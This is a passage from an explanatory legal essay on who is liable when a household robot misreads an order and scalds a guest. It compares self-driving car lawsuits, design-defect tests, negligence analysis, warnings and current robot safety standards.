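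Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks for an undisclosed sum. In 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for charging the company. Vasquez, however, was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

The software's misclassification of Herzberg is one of the closest parallels in the car cases to a robot misreading an order, but because of the settlement, no civil court decided whether it was a defect. The case is also a warning for the remote operators who help control some home robots, because an operator who is supposed to catch the machine's mistakes may be easier to blame than the company that designed it.

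*Nilsson v. General Motors*, the San Francisco motorcycle case, is useful mainly for how the plaintiff framed his claim. Oscar Nilsson alleged negligence rather than a product defect, claiming that the car itself had driven carelessly. GM accepted in its answer that the car had to drive with reasonable care, but denied that it had failed to do so. The parties settled in 2018, before any court decided whether a machine can owe such a duty. Anna would like this approach because a jury could ask what a careful person would have done in that kitchen. She would still need a legal basis for making a company pay for the robot's conduct.

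More recent suits involve cars with nobody at the wheel. Jenifer Hanki, a cyclist, sued the robotaxi company Waymo in San Francisco in June 2025. She alleged that a passenger had opened the door of a stopped car into her path, and that Waymo's system for alerting passengers to approaching cyclists had failed. Her claim resembles Anna's in that both plaintiffs say a user's ordinary mistake led to the harm and the company should have designed for it.

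The parking attendant's 2026 suit against Starship Technologies in Arizona involves a delivery robot in a university garage rather than a car on a road. A delivery robot has no driver or passenger to share the blame, and a garage has fewer settled rules than a street about who gives way. A ruling could therefore help establish how much care a company must take when its robot moves among people on foot. It would probably not help a court decide what a robot should do with an unclear order, because the dispute is about a collision.

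### What a verdict, a ruling and a settlement are worth

Tesla has settled at least two more cases since the *Benavides* verdict. 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a confidential settlement in September over a 2023 crash in California, in which a Model S hit a parked fire truck, killing the driver and badly injuring his brother. The judge had let the family pursue a claim that Tesla misrepresented what Autopilot could do. The report also mentions a June settlement over a pedestrian's death involving Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced system.

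A settlement sets no legal precedent. The company usually admits nothing, the terms are often secret, and courts generally do not accept a settlement as proof of fault. A company may settle to avoid facing a jury, but companies also settle weak claims to avoid legal costs and publicity. Insurers and lawyers who know the amounts can still use them to estimate what a similar claim is worth.

A jury verdict binds only the parties to the case. The *Benavides* jury decided what happened in one crash, and another jury could hear similar evidence and disagree. Tesla won the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, as Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes, though the driver in that case had been drinking. Juries also give no reasons for their verdicts. The *Benavides* jury's percentages do not show which of the three missing features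 it thought Tesla should have included, so Anna could not cite the verdict as authority for any of them.

Bloom's written order is more useful because it contains legal reasoning that another judge can adopt. But it is only persuasive authority, because a federal trial judge's decision does not bind other judges. In most of the order, she decided only whether a reasonable jury could find for the plaintiffs, and she did not rule that Autopilot was defective.

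A published decision from the Eleventh Circuit would carry more weight. Federal trial judges in Florida, Georgia and Alabama would have to follow its interpretation of Florida law unless Florida's own courts later took a different view. A state court in Arizona or California could ignore it. If Anna were burned in Florida, *Banner* would matter too, because federal courts applying state law normally follow the state's appeals courts.

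### Where the comparison with cars helps Anna

*Benavides* helps Anna most on foreseeable inattention. Bloom accepted that a jury could blame Tesla for a design that encouraged drivers to rely on Autopilot too much. Owners of household robots are likely to rely on them too much as well. Few people will keep watching a robot after it has fetched the right object fifty times. Tesla could at least say that it told drivers to keep watching, but people buy a household robot so they can do something else.

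The integrator's records could be used as evidence in the same way as McGee's strikeouts. If the logs show that the owner had often said "no, the other one" after the robot picked up the wrong thing, Anna could argue that the integrator knew about the misreadings and left the robot unchanged. Such evidence would also be central to any claim for punitive damages.

Tesla's best defence was that McGee overrode the system with his foot. The integrator would find that defence harder to use, because Anna's host only gave an order in the ordinary way. The integrator could argue that the order itself was an instruction to go.

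Marketing claims are also relevant to robot cases. Bloom judged whether the danger of relying on Autopilot was obvious by what an ordinary consumer would think, so it did not matter whether McGee had heard Tesla's claims. The evidence included statements by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, that cars on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers thought that the car could drive itself. WSHB, a law firm writing from the defence side, thinks the punitive award shows how marketing evidence can affect a jury. If the integrator had advertised that owners could talk to the robot as they would to a person, Anna could argue that the danger of a vague order was not obvious. The model developer may be less exposed if it advertises mainly to robot builders. Tesla argued in its motion that Musk's statements unfairly prejudiced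 the jury, and a new trial on that ground would make this kind of evidence riskier to use.

Bloom's approach to warnings would also affect robot makers. Tesla's screen told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. She treated these messages as instructions rather than warnings, because they did not mention the risk of injury or death. The manual mentioned that risk, but McGee had not read the manual, and there was evidence that drivers had trouble finding it on the touchscreen. A message in a robot's app that says "give clear instructions" would probably have the same weakness.

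The third similarity is limits on use. An integrator might write in its manual that the robot must not carry hot liquids, while its software lets the robot pick up anything it can lift. Anna could compare this to Tesla telling drivers in its manual not to use the system on roads where the software allowed it. The limit is harder to enforce in a kitchen, however, because a car can look up its road on a map, while a robot would need to recognize that a pot was hot. Anna would also have to show that the part of the robot that recognized the danger could have stopped the arm. As Tesla's explanation of shadow mode illustrates, a system can record a hazard without being able to act on it.

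### Where the comparison breaks down

McGee held a driving licence and had a legal duty to control his car, which probably helps explain why the jury put two-thirds of the fault on him. Nobody needs a licence to own a household robot, and no traffic code makes the owner responsible for its every movement. A jury might therefore blame Anna's host much less than the *Benavides* jury blamed McGee. Tesla's low share also mattered less because the victims were bystanders. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that a driver found 67% responsible would have recovered nothing under most states' rules for dividing fault.

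Anna also has no equivalent of traffic laws to rely on. In many states, breaking a safety law, such as by running a stop sign, can by itself establish carelessness. She would instead have to persuade the jury that the robot should have asked which pot, and the integrator would reply that a robot that asks too many questions is useless.

Insurance requirements also differ between cars and home robots. Almost every state requires drivers to carry liability insurance, and California requires companies that test driverless cars on its roads to have $5 million in cover. Some states also require insurance for delivery robots. Florida, for example, requires their operators to carry at least $100,000. The owner of a home robot generally has no such duty. A home insurance policy might cover Anna's burn, but the owner may not have one, and it may exclude this kind of accident. Anna therefore has more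 reason than most crash victims to pursue the companies.

The biggest difference is that a car has the same task whoever is in it, which is to follow the road and avoid hitting things. Engineers can test the same situations repeatedly, and the *Benavides* experts could name features that suited that task. Even then, Tesla could defend its braking system by showing that it matched the tests regulators used in 2019. A household robot gets a new task with every order, and the right behaviour depends on what the speaker wants and what is in the room. Tesla could also compare its car with dozens of others, but a company selling one of the first household robots has few competing designs to compare with its own. Anna would have to propose a safeguard that works across many different orders, such as asking before it moves anything hot, and show that the robot would still be worth having with that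 safeguard.

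## Testing whether the robot's design was defective

American courts use two main tests for a defective design, and only one would require Anna to propose a safeguard. Which one she can use depends on the state, and sometimes on how the company advertised the robot.

### The two tests and how states use them

The risk-utility test comes from section 2(b) of the third Restatement. A design fails it if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk of harm, and the product is "not reasonably safe" without that alternative. Anna would have to show that the integrator could have foreseen a scalding, that a safer design was feasible, and that it would have prevented her burn or made it less serious. The court would then weigh the harm that the safer design prevents against its disadvantages, including added expense and any loss of usefulness.

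In *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs*, Twerski and Henderson (2009) describe how they wrote this rule as the Restatement's reporters, the scholars who draft its text. They adapted it from Judge Learned Hand's formula for negligence, under which it is careless to skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Many courts were attached to the idea that product liability was strict, and the two did not want to go down in history as "the guys who tried to kill strict products liability", so they kept the word "negligence" out of the rule itself.

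Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in an intended or foreseeable way. Anna would not need to propose an alternative design. She would argue that nobody expects a household robot to bring a guest boiling water, and most jurors would probably agree. The integrator could reply that very few people have lived with such a robot, so ordinary consumers have no settled expectations of it. Twerski and Henderson dislike this test because they think jurors who apply it rely on their own experience instead of the evidence and come close to deciding on a whim.

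Twerski and Henderson counted 25 states where court decisions clearly supported section 2(b) in 2009. They argue that most other states reach the same results under different names. In *Mikolajczyk v. Ford* (2008), for example, the Illinois Supreme Court declined to adopt section 2(b), but it let either side trigger a risk-utility test by offering risk-utility evidence. Consumer expectations are one of several factors in that test. Connecticut's highest court ruled in 1997 that plaintiffs don't have to show an alternative design, but Twerski and Henderson found no ordinary design case there that had reached a jury without evidence of one. They were defending their own rule, and their survey is 17 years old, so Anna's lawyer would need to check the current law in her state.

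Florida courts use both tests, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce explains in its brief supporting Tesla. California also uses both, but reserves the consumer-expectations test for products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience. California's version of the risk-utility test would help Anna considerably, because once she showed that the design caused her burn, the integrator would have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

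A New York case about a roasting pan, *Castro v. QVC Network* (1998), shows that the choice of test can matter. QVC, a television shopping channel, advertised the pan as suitable for a 25-pound turkey. The handles were so small that the buyer could grip them with only two fingers of each hand. When she lifted the pan, the turkey tipped towards her and hot fat burned her foot and ankle. The trial judge told the jury only about the risk-utility test, and the buyer lost. A federal appeals court reversed the decision because a pan's overall benefits can outweigh its risks even if it is unsafe for its advertised use.

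Twerski and Henderson think such cases are rare and may really be about broken promises. Anna's lawyer should still look at the integrator's advertisements, because a video of the robot serving soup to guests would be useful evidence of what consumers expected.

### Whether one bad output is a manufacturing defect

Anna would prefer to prove a manufacturing defect, because a company is liable for one even if it took every possible care. But every robot with the same model shares the tendency to misread, so that tendency is part of the design. Her accident looks a little like a manufacturing defect because thousands of other robots may have brought the right pot, but chance determines which robot misreads an instruction and burns someone.

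Inadequate training data may be a manufacturing defect rather than a design defect. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) explains that this depends on what counts as the "product." If the product is only the trained parameters, the numbers that turn an input into an output, then the training data resembles a raw material, and a model trained on bad data could have a manufacturing defect, like a part made from a bad batch of steel. If the product also includes the training process, the data is part of the design. Herbosch sees a compelling case for treating inadequate data as a manufacturing defect, but acknowledges that no established case law does so and that models make errors for other reasons too.

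Anna would still face the problem that defeated the manufacturing-defect claim in *Benavides*, because a developer that trained its model on the data it chose has made the product it intended, even if it chose badly. She would have a better claim if the data departed from the developer's specification, for instance because workers had labelled videos of someone carrying a full pot as "bring the empty pot", contrary to their instructions.

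She could also argue that the scalding was a malfunction. Under section 3 of the third Restatement, a plaintiff whose product failed to do its obvious job does not need to prove an alternative design. Twerski and Henderson give the example of a car whose steering fails as the buyer drives it out of the dealership.

Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, worries that this rule could cover far too many AI accidents. An airbag is specified by its physical triggers, so if it inflates as specified and still hurts someone, it has not malfunctioned. AI safety measures are usually written as goals, such as "do not crash". Every crash then departs from what the developer intended and counts as a malfunction, however good the design was. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax", because a company takes on strict liability by adding a safety measure. In Anna's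 case, an integrator that had programmed the robot never to scald anyone could be worse off than one that had never considered the danger.

He proposes returning to the consumer-expectations test in section 402A of the second Restatement. Consumers who have been adequately warned do not expect a product to be free of all risk, so an accident alone would not prove a defect. This reasoning fits the robot's owner better than a guest like Anna, because a warning to the owner does not change what she expected.

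Geistfeld's view may be especially influential because he is a reporter for the American Law Institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a project that began in October 2024. The institute scheduled a meeting on a draft for 26 June 2026. Courts would be free to ignore the finished principles, as they are with a Restatement.

For now, Anna's most promising claim is probably that the robot's design was defective. In most states, she would need to identify a specific alternative to the design of the robot that burned her.

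### Safer designs Anna could propose

Every plausible alternative would make the robot slower, less willing to help, less useful or more expensive.

| Safer design | What would have happened to Anna | Delay | Refusals | Lost usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask when two objects fit the words | The robot asks "which pot?" | Several seconds per question, or longer if the owner has left the room | Few, provided someone answers | Owners may tire of the questions and do the job themselves |
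| Refuse to carry hot liquids near people | The boiling pot stays on the stove | Almost none | Every request for tea or soup | Large for someone who cannot safely lift a kettle |
| Add a safety layer independent of the model | A heat sensor stops the robot before it reaches her | Stops for false alarms | Some warm but harmless items | Small, apart from the cost of the parts |
| Restrict the robot to a list of tasks | The robot rejects the order, or fetches only from the table | None for listed tasks | Everything not on the list | Most of the reason for buying a general-purpose robot |
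| Use a better-tested model | The robot is more likely to choose the empty pot | None in use, but a later launch | Could rise or fall | Little, though the price may go up |

Making the robot ask about doubtful orders may be the easiest of these to build, since Yeke and colleagues got one Google model to question far more faulty orders just by changing its prompt. Anna's expert should also count needless questions. Herbosch notes that people who often have to override a system's warnings pay less attention to the ones that matter, so an owner who has already confirmed two hundred orders may confirm the next one without looking at the stove.

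A rule against carrying any hot liquid would have protected Anna, but it would also stop the robot from doing the job some owners need most. A court applying the risk-utility test has to count that loss. A narrower rule would let the robot carry hot drinks in a closed container and put them down on a table, but not hand them to anyone.

In *AI robots can go rogue*, Barez (2026) argues for safety layers that still work when the model is wrong, including zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter and a physical emergency brake. He also explains that safety in a home is difficult to program because pouring from a kettle is the same movement whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. A fixed no-entry zone would stop a household robot from handing anyone a glass of water, so the layer would need to account for what the robot is holding, which is why a heat sensor is so important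 to Anna's case.

Choi (2019) makes a legal argument for this kind of design in *Crashworthy Code*. In the late 1960s, courts began to hold carmakers liable for designs that injured people in a crash, even if the designs had not caused it. Choi proposes the same approach for software that controls machines. Because some software failures are inevitable, a company would be liable for leaving out reasonable ways to limit the harm rather than for every failure. According to a review on the legal-scholarship site Jotwell, courts would inspect the code for reasonable fault-tolerance techniques, which keep a system safe after part of it has failed.

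In Anna's case, this means assuming that the robot will sometimes pick the wrong pot. It could still have walked slowly, kept a lid on the pot and stopped a metre away from her. But fault tolerance often depends on the system detecting a failure, and a misreading may produce no error signal. So the robot would have to take these precautions with every hot pot, including the ones its owner wanted.

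The restricted task list is legally the weakest proposal. Twerski and Henderson write that American courts have never declared a whole category of products defective when no safer version was possible. Alcoholic drinks would be safer without alcohol, but nobody would buy them for the same purpose. A New York court rejected a claim that the existence of "light" cigarettes made ordinary ones defective, because it did not regard the two as substitutes. The integrator would argue that a robot limited to ten fixed tasks is likewise a different product. Anna could answer by proposing a fixed list only for hot or sharp objects, so the robot could still take open-ended orders about everything else.

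The integrator might instead have sold the heat check as an optional extra. Trial Magazine, which is written for plaintiffs' lawyers, describes a Minnesota decision about a dockboard, a ramp for loading trucks. The manufacturer had offered its customer a safety device and argued that this ended its responsibility. The state's Supreme Court disagreed, though it let the jury consider the cost of making the device standard. The same reasoning could apply to a safety setting that the integrator left off by default.

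### Working out whether the safeguard was worth its cost

Suppose the integrator sells 50,000 robots and they scald ten people over their working lives, causing each person a $400,000 loss. Anna proposes a question-and-heat check. When the robot is about to carry something hot towards a person, a sensor detects the heat and the robot asks the owner to confirm. The check would prevent 80% of the scalds.

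| | All 50,000 robots | Per robot |
|---|---|---|
| Harm without the check | $4,000,000 | $80 |
| Harm the check prevents | $3,200,000 | $64 |
| Cost of building and testing it | $1,250,000 | $25 |
| Cost of users' delay | $1,000,000 | $20 |
| Total cost | $2,250,000 | $45 |
| Benefit minus cost | $950,000 | $19 |

The check prevents $64 of harm per robot and costs $45, so a robot without it fails the risk-utility test.

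The integrator would probably attack the $20 for delay, which is the hardest of these figures to measure. If building and testing still cost $25, the result reverses once delay costs more than $39 per robot. If an owner's time is worth $20 an hour and each question takes six seconds, $20 of delay represents 600 questions, or about one every three days over five years. The $39 limit represents 1,170 questions, or roughly two every three days. A robot that asks only about hot objects might stay well below the limit, while one that asks about every cup and towel would exceed it within months.

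The check would have no net benefit if inattentive owners approved so many wrong pots that it prevented only 56% of scalds. It would also have no net benefit if the robots would have scalded only seven people without it, because it would then prevent $2.24 million of harm at a cost of $2.25 million.

That number is very uncertain. Even if an earlier fleet of the same size had scalded exactly ten people, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying average would run from about 5 to 18. The experts on each side could choose defensible figures and reach opposite conclusions. Jurors may rely more on whether the precaution seems obvious to them, and checking whether a pot is hot before carrying it to a guest probably would seem obvious.

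The integrator would not help itself much by also arguing that a simple question, without the sensor, would have achieved nearly as much for less money. If the cheaper version would have prevented Anna's burn, it is another reasonable alternative that the integrator left out.

### Choosing the right comparison

An alternative design must be more specific than "the integrator should have used a better model." In *Kass v. West Bend* (2004), a coffee maker tipped over and scalded a small child. A federal court applying New York law ended the case before trial because the family's expert had proposed a safer design without testing it properly. Herbosch accepts that an alternative design can include different training data or techniques. Anna would need to name a particular model that the integrator could have bought at the time, run the recorded scene through it thousands of times, and show that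 it brings the boiling pot less often.

The integrator would respond that nobody can test every situation. Herbosch takes this objection seriously. After a self-driving car crash, for example, the victim would have to show that the developer could reasonably have anticipated and tested for that kind of crash, and the range of possible crashes may make full testing impossibly expensive. The objection is less persuasive when an instruction mentions a pot and the kitchen has two. Yeke and colleagues have already tested for this kind of ambiguity, and a developer could do the same without predicting the layout of any particular kitchen.

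The two sides may also disagree about whether to compare the robot with a human helper. Herbosch thinks the risk of doing the same job without AI is relevant to whether a product is reasonably safe, but should not be the only benchmark. Geistfeld gave the human comparison a larger role in his earlier work on driverless cars. According to NYU Law's summary of that work, a manufacturer may avoid liability if data from its whole fleet shows that the car is at least twice as safe as a conventional one.

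That threshold is less suitable for household robots. There are extensive statistics on human driving, but probably no equivalent figures for how often people scald their guests while fetching pots. A robot could also have a better safety record than a person even though the company left out a cheap improvement. Suppose human helpers would have scalded 25 people in the time the robots scalded ten. The robots would be more than twice as safe, but the question-and-heat check would still prevent eight of the ten scalds and cost less than the harm from those eight.

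The risk-utility test compares one design with another, so the best rival robot is usually a more relevant comparison than a person. A competitor's robot that checks for heat would be good evidence that the safeguard is practical. It would be weaker evidence if that robot cost three times as much or could not carry a pot.

The test concerns the design's effect on everyone, not just the one badly burned guest jurors will hear about. In *Mikolajczyk*, a driver's seat gave way backwards in a rear-end collision and the driver suffered severe brain damage. Ford presented evidence that this kind of seat was safer overall, across many types of crash and sizes of passenger. In *Crespo v. Chrysler* (1999), a federal court overturned a verdict about an airbag because the plaintiff needed a design that would be safer for all users, not just one that would have spared the victim. If Anna's preferred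 model chose pots more reliably but dropped more knives, the integrator could make the same argument.

Fleet averages can also make a robot look safer than it is. A household robot might spend most of its working hours folding towels, and a good record with towels is no evidence that it handles boiling water safely. Choi's proposal helps here because it has courts examine software in segments and base liability on whether it includes adequate fault tolerance. The fairest test would probably compare the whole fleet's record with and without the check, but only on jobs that involve hot liquids.

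Twerski and Henderson report that most American courts do not hold a seller responsible for information that was unavailable when it sold the product, although a small minority do. A Florida statute requires the court to consider the scientific and technical knowledge that existed "at the time of manufacture". This is often called the state-of-the-art rule, and it protects a company from having an old product judged by newer standards.

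A robot model can be outdated within a few months, as Google's July and November releases illustrate. If the integrator built Anna's robot in August, she could not use the November model to prove that the robot's design was defective.

The outcome is less clear if the robot downloaded the November model before it burned Anna. The Florida rule is hard to apply to a product whose most important part may change after the owner takes it home. Anna could argue that each update is a new product supplied on a new date. If the integrator had a safer model but did not send it to existing robots, her complaint would be about the integrator's conduct after the sale, which fits a negligence claim better.

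The heat check avoids most of this problem because temperature sensors have existed for decades, and a robot can use one whichever language model it runs. So Anna should probably make the check her main alternative design and treat a better model as a secondary argument.

### Why a warning seldom replaces a safer design

Section 2(c) of the Restatement covers inadequate warnings. Herbosch suggests that the developer of an AI agent might avoid product liability by warning people adequately about its risks. However, under the Restatement's comments, a company that can reasonably design a danger out of a product cannot substitute a warning that leaves much of the danger in place.

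A warning to "speak clearly" would leave nearly all of the risk in place. Anna's host probably thought that "bring the pot to Anna" was clear, because the host meant the empty pot on the table. The warning doesn't identify the words the robot tends to misinterpret. A better warning would tell owners that the robot may bring a boiling pot when they mean a cold one, and that they should say which pot they want. Owners would still forget, particularly with guests in the house.

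As a rough estimate from the earlier figures, if a warning prevented three of the ten scalds, the check would no longer be worth its cost, because it would prevent only $2.24 million of the remaining harm. A specific warning on the robot's screen whenever the stove was hot might prevent that many scalds, but a sentence in a manual almost certainly would not.

An integrator might also argue that household robots are "unavoidably unsafe", the term used in section 402A of the second Restatement for useful products that nobody yet knows how to make safe. Its example is the rabies vaccine, which can have serious side effects but prevents a terrible death. The comparison is weak if a $25 check would prevent most of the scalds.

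The Washington Supreme Court's *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc* (2017) is the leading robot case on who must receive a warning. It involved the da Vinci surgical robot, the same system as in *Mracek*. Fred Taylor had prostate surgery in 2008. His surgeon had done two supervised operations with the robot and was using it on his own for the first time. Intuitive had advised surgeons not to use the robot on obese patients or people who had already had lower abdominal surgery. Taylor weighed 280 pounds and had had three such operations. During the surgery, the wall of his rectum tore. He never fully recovered and died about four years later.

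Intuitive had warned the surgeon, and the jury found it not negligent. The Washington Supreme Court set that verdict aside because the trial judge had not told the jury that Intuitive also had to warn the hospital, which had bought the robot and decided which surgeons could use it. Intuitive relied on the learned-intermediary rule, under which a manufacturer can meet its duty to warn a patient by warning the doctor. The court held that this rule applies to the duty to warn patients and does not excuse a failure to warn the purchaser. It added that an aircraft manufacturer would give its manual to the airline as well as the pilots.

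The court also applied strict liability to the warning claim. The next jury could therefore find Intuitive liable for inadequate warnings even if the company had taken reasonable care over them.

In a private home, the purchaser and the user are often the same person, so *Taylor* would add little for Anna. It matters more when a hotel or care home buys the robots and its staff give the orders. The integrator would then have to warn the business about the danger of misreadings, not just individual workers through an app, so that managers could train staff or keep the robots out of the kitchen. Herbosch reads the law as requiring warnings for the people who use or oversee the system, not for the person it injures, which suggests that nobody had to warn Anna directly.

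Lawyers disagree about how widely *Taylor* applies. A summary on JD Supra suggests that it may apply to any manufacturer that sells through intermediaries. The law firm Morrison Foerster, writing from the defence side, calls it an outlier that other states are unlikely to follow. The court relied heavily on the wording of Washington's product liability statute, which refers to warnings provided "with the product", so courts elsewhere can easily distinguish it.

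If other courts did follow it, a model developer would have good reason to give the integrator that buys its model a detailed warning. A developer that knew its model often chose the wrong object when two objects matched the instruction could disclose the error rate and recommend a check before the robot moves anything hot. An integrator that received this warning and left out the check would find it very hard to argue that Anna's burn was unforeseeable.

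## Deciding whether anyone was careless

Anna can bring a negligence claim alongside her claim that the robot's design was defective. Negligence is probably her only claim against the owner, who did not make or sell anything. Against the two companies, a negligence claim lets her use evidence about people's decisions, such as an engineer's choice to skip a test.

She has to prove the same four elements against each defendant: a duty of care, a breach of that duty, causation and damage. She can easily prove damage, because a burn is a physical injury and hers cost $400,000. If the robot had carried the boiling pot past her without spilling, she would have no claim, however careless everyone had been.

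Duty should not be difficult to establish either. Rachum-Twaig, in *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?* (2020), expects courts to accept that manufacturers, operators and even users of AI robots owe a general duty of care to potential victims. The robot owes Anna no duty because it is not a legal person.

The integrator's duty goes back to *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), in which a car's wooden wheel collapsed and injured the driver. Buick had bought the wheel from another company, and it had no contract with the driver because it had sold the car to a dealer. New York's highest court still held Buick liable because a reasonable inspection would have revealed the weak wood. An integrator that puts another company's language model in a robot is in much the same position.

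The developer is one step further from Anna. Herbosch writes that software developers typically have a duty to build reliable software and a duty to tell users how to use it reliably. A developer that sells a model for controlling robots can hardly deny that a faulty model might hurt someone. It would have a better argument if the integrator had put a general chatbot model in a robot without telling the developer.

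### Weighing precautions with the Hand formula

Judge Learned Hand's formula, the model for the risk-utility test, is one way to decide whether a defendant breached its duty. He set it out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was ashore. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident it would prevent and L is the loss if the accident happens.

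Applied mechanically, the formula makes almost every robot owner careless. Saying "the empty pot" instead of "the pot" would have taken Anna's host perhaps two extra seconds. If the host's time is worth $20 an hour, B is about one cent. With a $400,000 loss, leaving out "empty" would be careless if including it would prevent a scald more than once in 36 million orders.

This calculation leaves out the effort of noticing that an order is ambiguous. Suppose only one order in 10,000 is both ambiguous and dangerous, and the owner has to spend two seconds checking every order to catch it. The burden of catching that order is then about $111, and skipping the checks is careless only if more than one in 3,600 such orders leads to a scald. An owner can estimate that rate only by watching the robot make mistakes, so the case against Anna's host depends heavily on what the robot had done before.

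The negligence calculation for the integrator is much like the risk-utility calculation for the question-and-heat check, but it depends on what the integrator knew, or should have found out, when it made its decision. Suppose a careful study before launch had predicted two scalds across the fleet instead of ten. The check would have appeared to prevent $640,000 of harm at a cost of $2.25 million, and a reasonable firm might have left it out. Anna could still win on the defect claim in the few states that judge a design using what people have learned since the sale.

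A company can also be careless in ways that have little to do with the design, such as ignoring complaints or letting an untrained operator control the robot remotely. But if Anna argues only that the integrator designed the robot carelessly, many courts would reject her negligence claim once the jury had found no defect.

### Whether anyone could have foreseen the burn

People are careless only about dangers they could reasonably have foreseen. Rachum-Twaig argues that AI robots are "unforeseeable by design". Engineers use machine learning because they cannot list every situation in advance, and adding enough fixed rules to make a robot predictable would remove the flexibility they wanted. On this view, neither company could have estimated P and L before the accident, and a court could not say afterwards what the estimates should have been.

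Herbosch replies that only the category of harm has to be foreseeable. It is enough that a robot that lifts pots and follows casual speech might bring somebody something hot, even if nobody predicted that this robot would choose the pot on the stove that evening. Rachum-Twaig accepts this for many accidents, including one where a self-driving car runs a red light for no reason anyone can explain. He is more worried about future robots that could cause almost any type of harm. If courts treat every harm as foreseeable, foreseeability will no longer limit liability.

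General-purpose household robots make that worry more realistic. Herbosch's reply relies on current systems having specific tasks with easily identified dangers, and he acknowledges that this may change. If an owner says "turn off that noise" and the robot unplugs a guest's oxygen machine, a court could describe the harm broadly, as an injury from a misread order, or narrowly, as suffocation caused by a robot pulling out a plug. The harm is foreseeable under the broad description but probably not under the narrow one. As Rachum-Twaig points out, deciding what counts as foreseeable is partly a judgement about who ought to pay.

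Herbosch has the better argument in Anna's case. Scalds are among the most familiar kitchen injuries, and published tests, such as those by Yeke and colleagues, show that robot models often fail to question ambiguous orders. A developer that sold its model after those results came out would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the mistake.

Yao explains that a 2025 California statute, AB 316, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that its autonomy is a defence in itself. Defendants can still dispute foreseeability and causation. Yao notes that showing a general type of error was foreseeable helps establish a duty of care, but does not settle how to divide the fault.

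### Evidence of care

The companies' own test results would probably be the most important evidence. Herbosch warns that no single measure shows whether an AI system is good enough. A tool that reads medical scans can miss a tumour or raise a false alarm, and reducing one kind of error often increases the other. Similarly, a household robot can fail to ask about a boiling pot or ask needlessly about an empty one.

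The integrator chooses the balance between those errors, and a jury can examine its reasons. Suppose its emails show that reviewers found the robot's questions annoying, so a manager cut them from twelve a day to two, even though scalds tripled in simulation. Anna could then point to a dated decision by a named person, which jurors may find easier to judge than a model's training. The integrator would have a stronger defense if it had considered having the robot ask only about hot objects and had rejected that option for a good reason.

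In Herbosch's view, developers can stop improving a model when more training would cost more than it is worth, and they are not careless just because a rival's model or a person does better. But he expects them to keep accurate performance logs, especially if they update the model after release.

Earlier incidents can show that a company knew about a danger, but courts usually require them to be substantially similar to the accident in the case. A report that another robot had served someone from the wrong pan of hot soup would almost certainly qualify. A report that a robot had fetched the wrong towel would less clearly qualify. The same fault in the model could cause both mistakes, but Anna's expert would need to show the connection.

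A company can also show care by releasing a robot in stages. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that earlier versions of Agility Robotics' humanoid, Digit, had to work behind physical barriers. Agility had recorded more than 65,000 hours of operation when it announced Digit 5 in September, which is meant to work near people without barriers. An Agility executive said that the way to get robots into homes is to start in industry.

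That is useful experience, but a fleet of 50,000 household robots working an hour a day would exceed it in less than two days. Moving bins in a warehouse also reveals little about how a robot interprets "the pot". An integrator could get more relevant evidence by first selling a few hundred robots that cannot lift anything hot and reviewing every instruction their owners had to correct.

Industry custom also counts as evidence, but a company can follow it and still be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that they could have avoided with working radios. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but Judge Hand still found the tugs at fault because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Household robot makers have had little time to develop customs, so the integrator would probably rely more on formal safety standards.

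### What the safety standards cover

The main robot standards, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), are generally voluntary in the United States unless a law or contract requires them. A jury can treat following a standard as evidence of care and departing from it as evidence of carelessness, but neither is conclusive.

ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025. The Robot Report notes that the new edition absorbed a separate specification for robots that work alongside people. OEM Magazine's *ISO Publishes New Industrial Robot Safety Standards* lists the main additions as functional safety (protective systems, such as an emergency stop, working reliably when needed), collaborative robots and cybersecurity, none of which concerns whether a robot has understood an order.

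ISO 13482 is more relevant to Anna. The current edition, ISO (2014), covers personal care robots, including "mobile servant" robots, and has a separate clause on hazards from incorrect autonomous decisions. The companion test methods, ISO (2020), include procedures for surface temperature, collisions and stability on slopes, but the only test listed specifically for autonomous decisions is object identification. That test could show whether a robot can tell a pot from a cup, but not whether it can identify the pot the speaker wants. The tests for command devices cover problems such as a lost connection or two controllers sending orders at once.

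The replacement, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026 and does not appear to have come out since. An earlier draft, from 2024, has clauses on autonomous decisions and user interfaces, but none specifically on understanding speech or written instructions. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee criticizes the update for setting no limits and proposing no test methods for the complexities of people and robots working together.

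ISO 25785, the planned safety standard for balancing robots, will not fill this gap. It was proposed because existing industrial standards did not address machines that fall over when they lose power. The standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, was still a committee draft in June 2026. It applies only to workplaces that restrict public access, so it would not cover a humanoid in a kitchen.

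The International Electrotechnical Commission has a separate draft standard for household robots, IEC 63682. It covers reasonably foreseeable hazards from indoor robots, according to *Robots for household and similar use* (2026) by DIN, the German standards body. The draft had reached the committee-vote stage by June.

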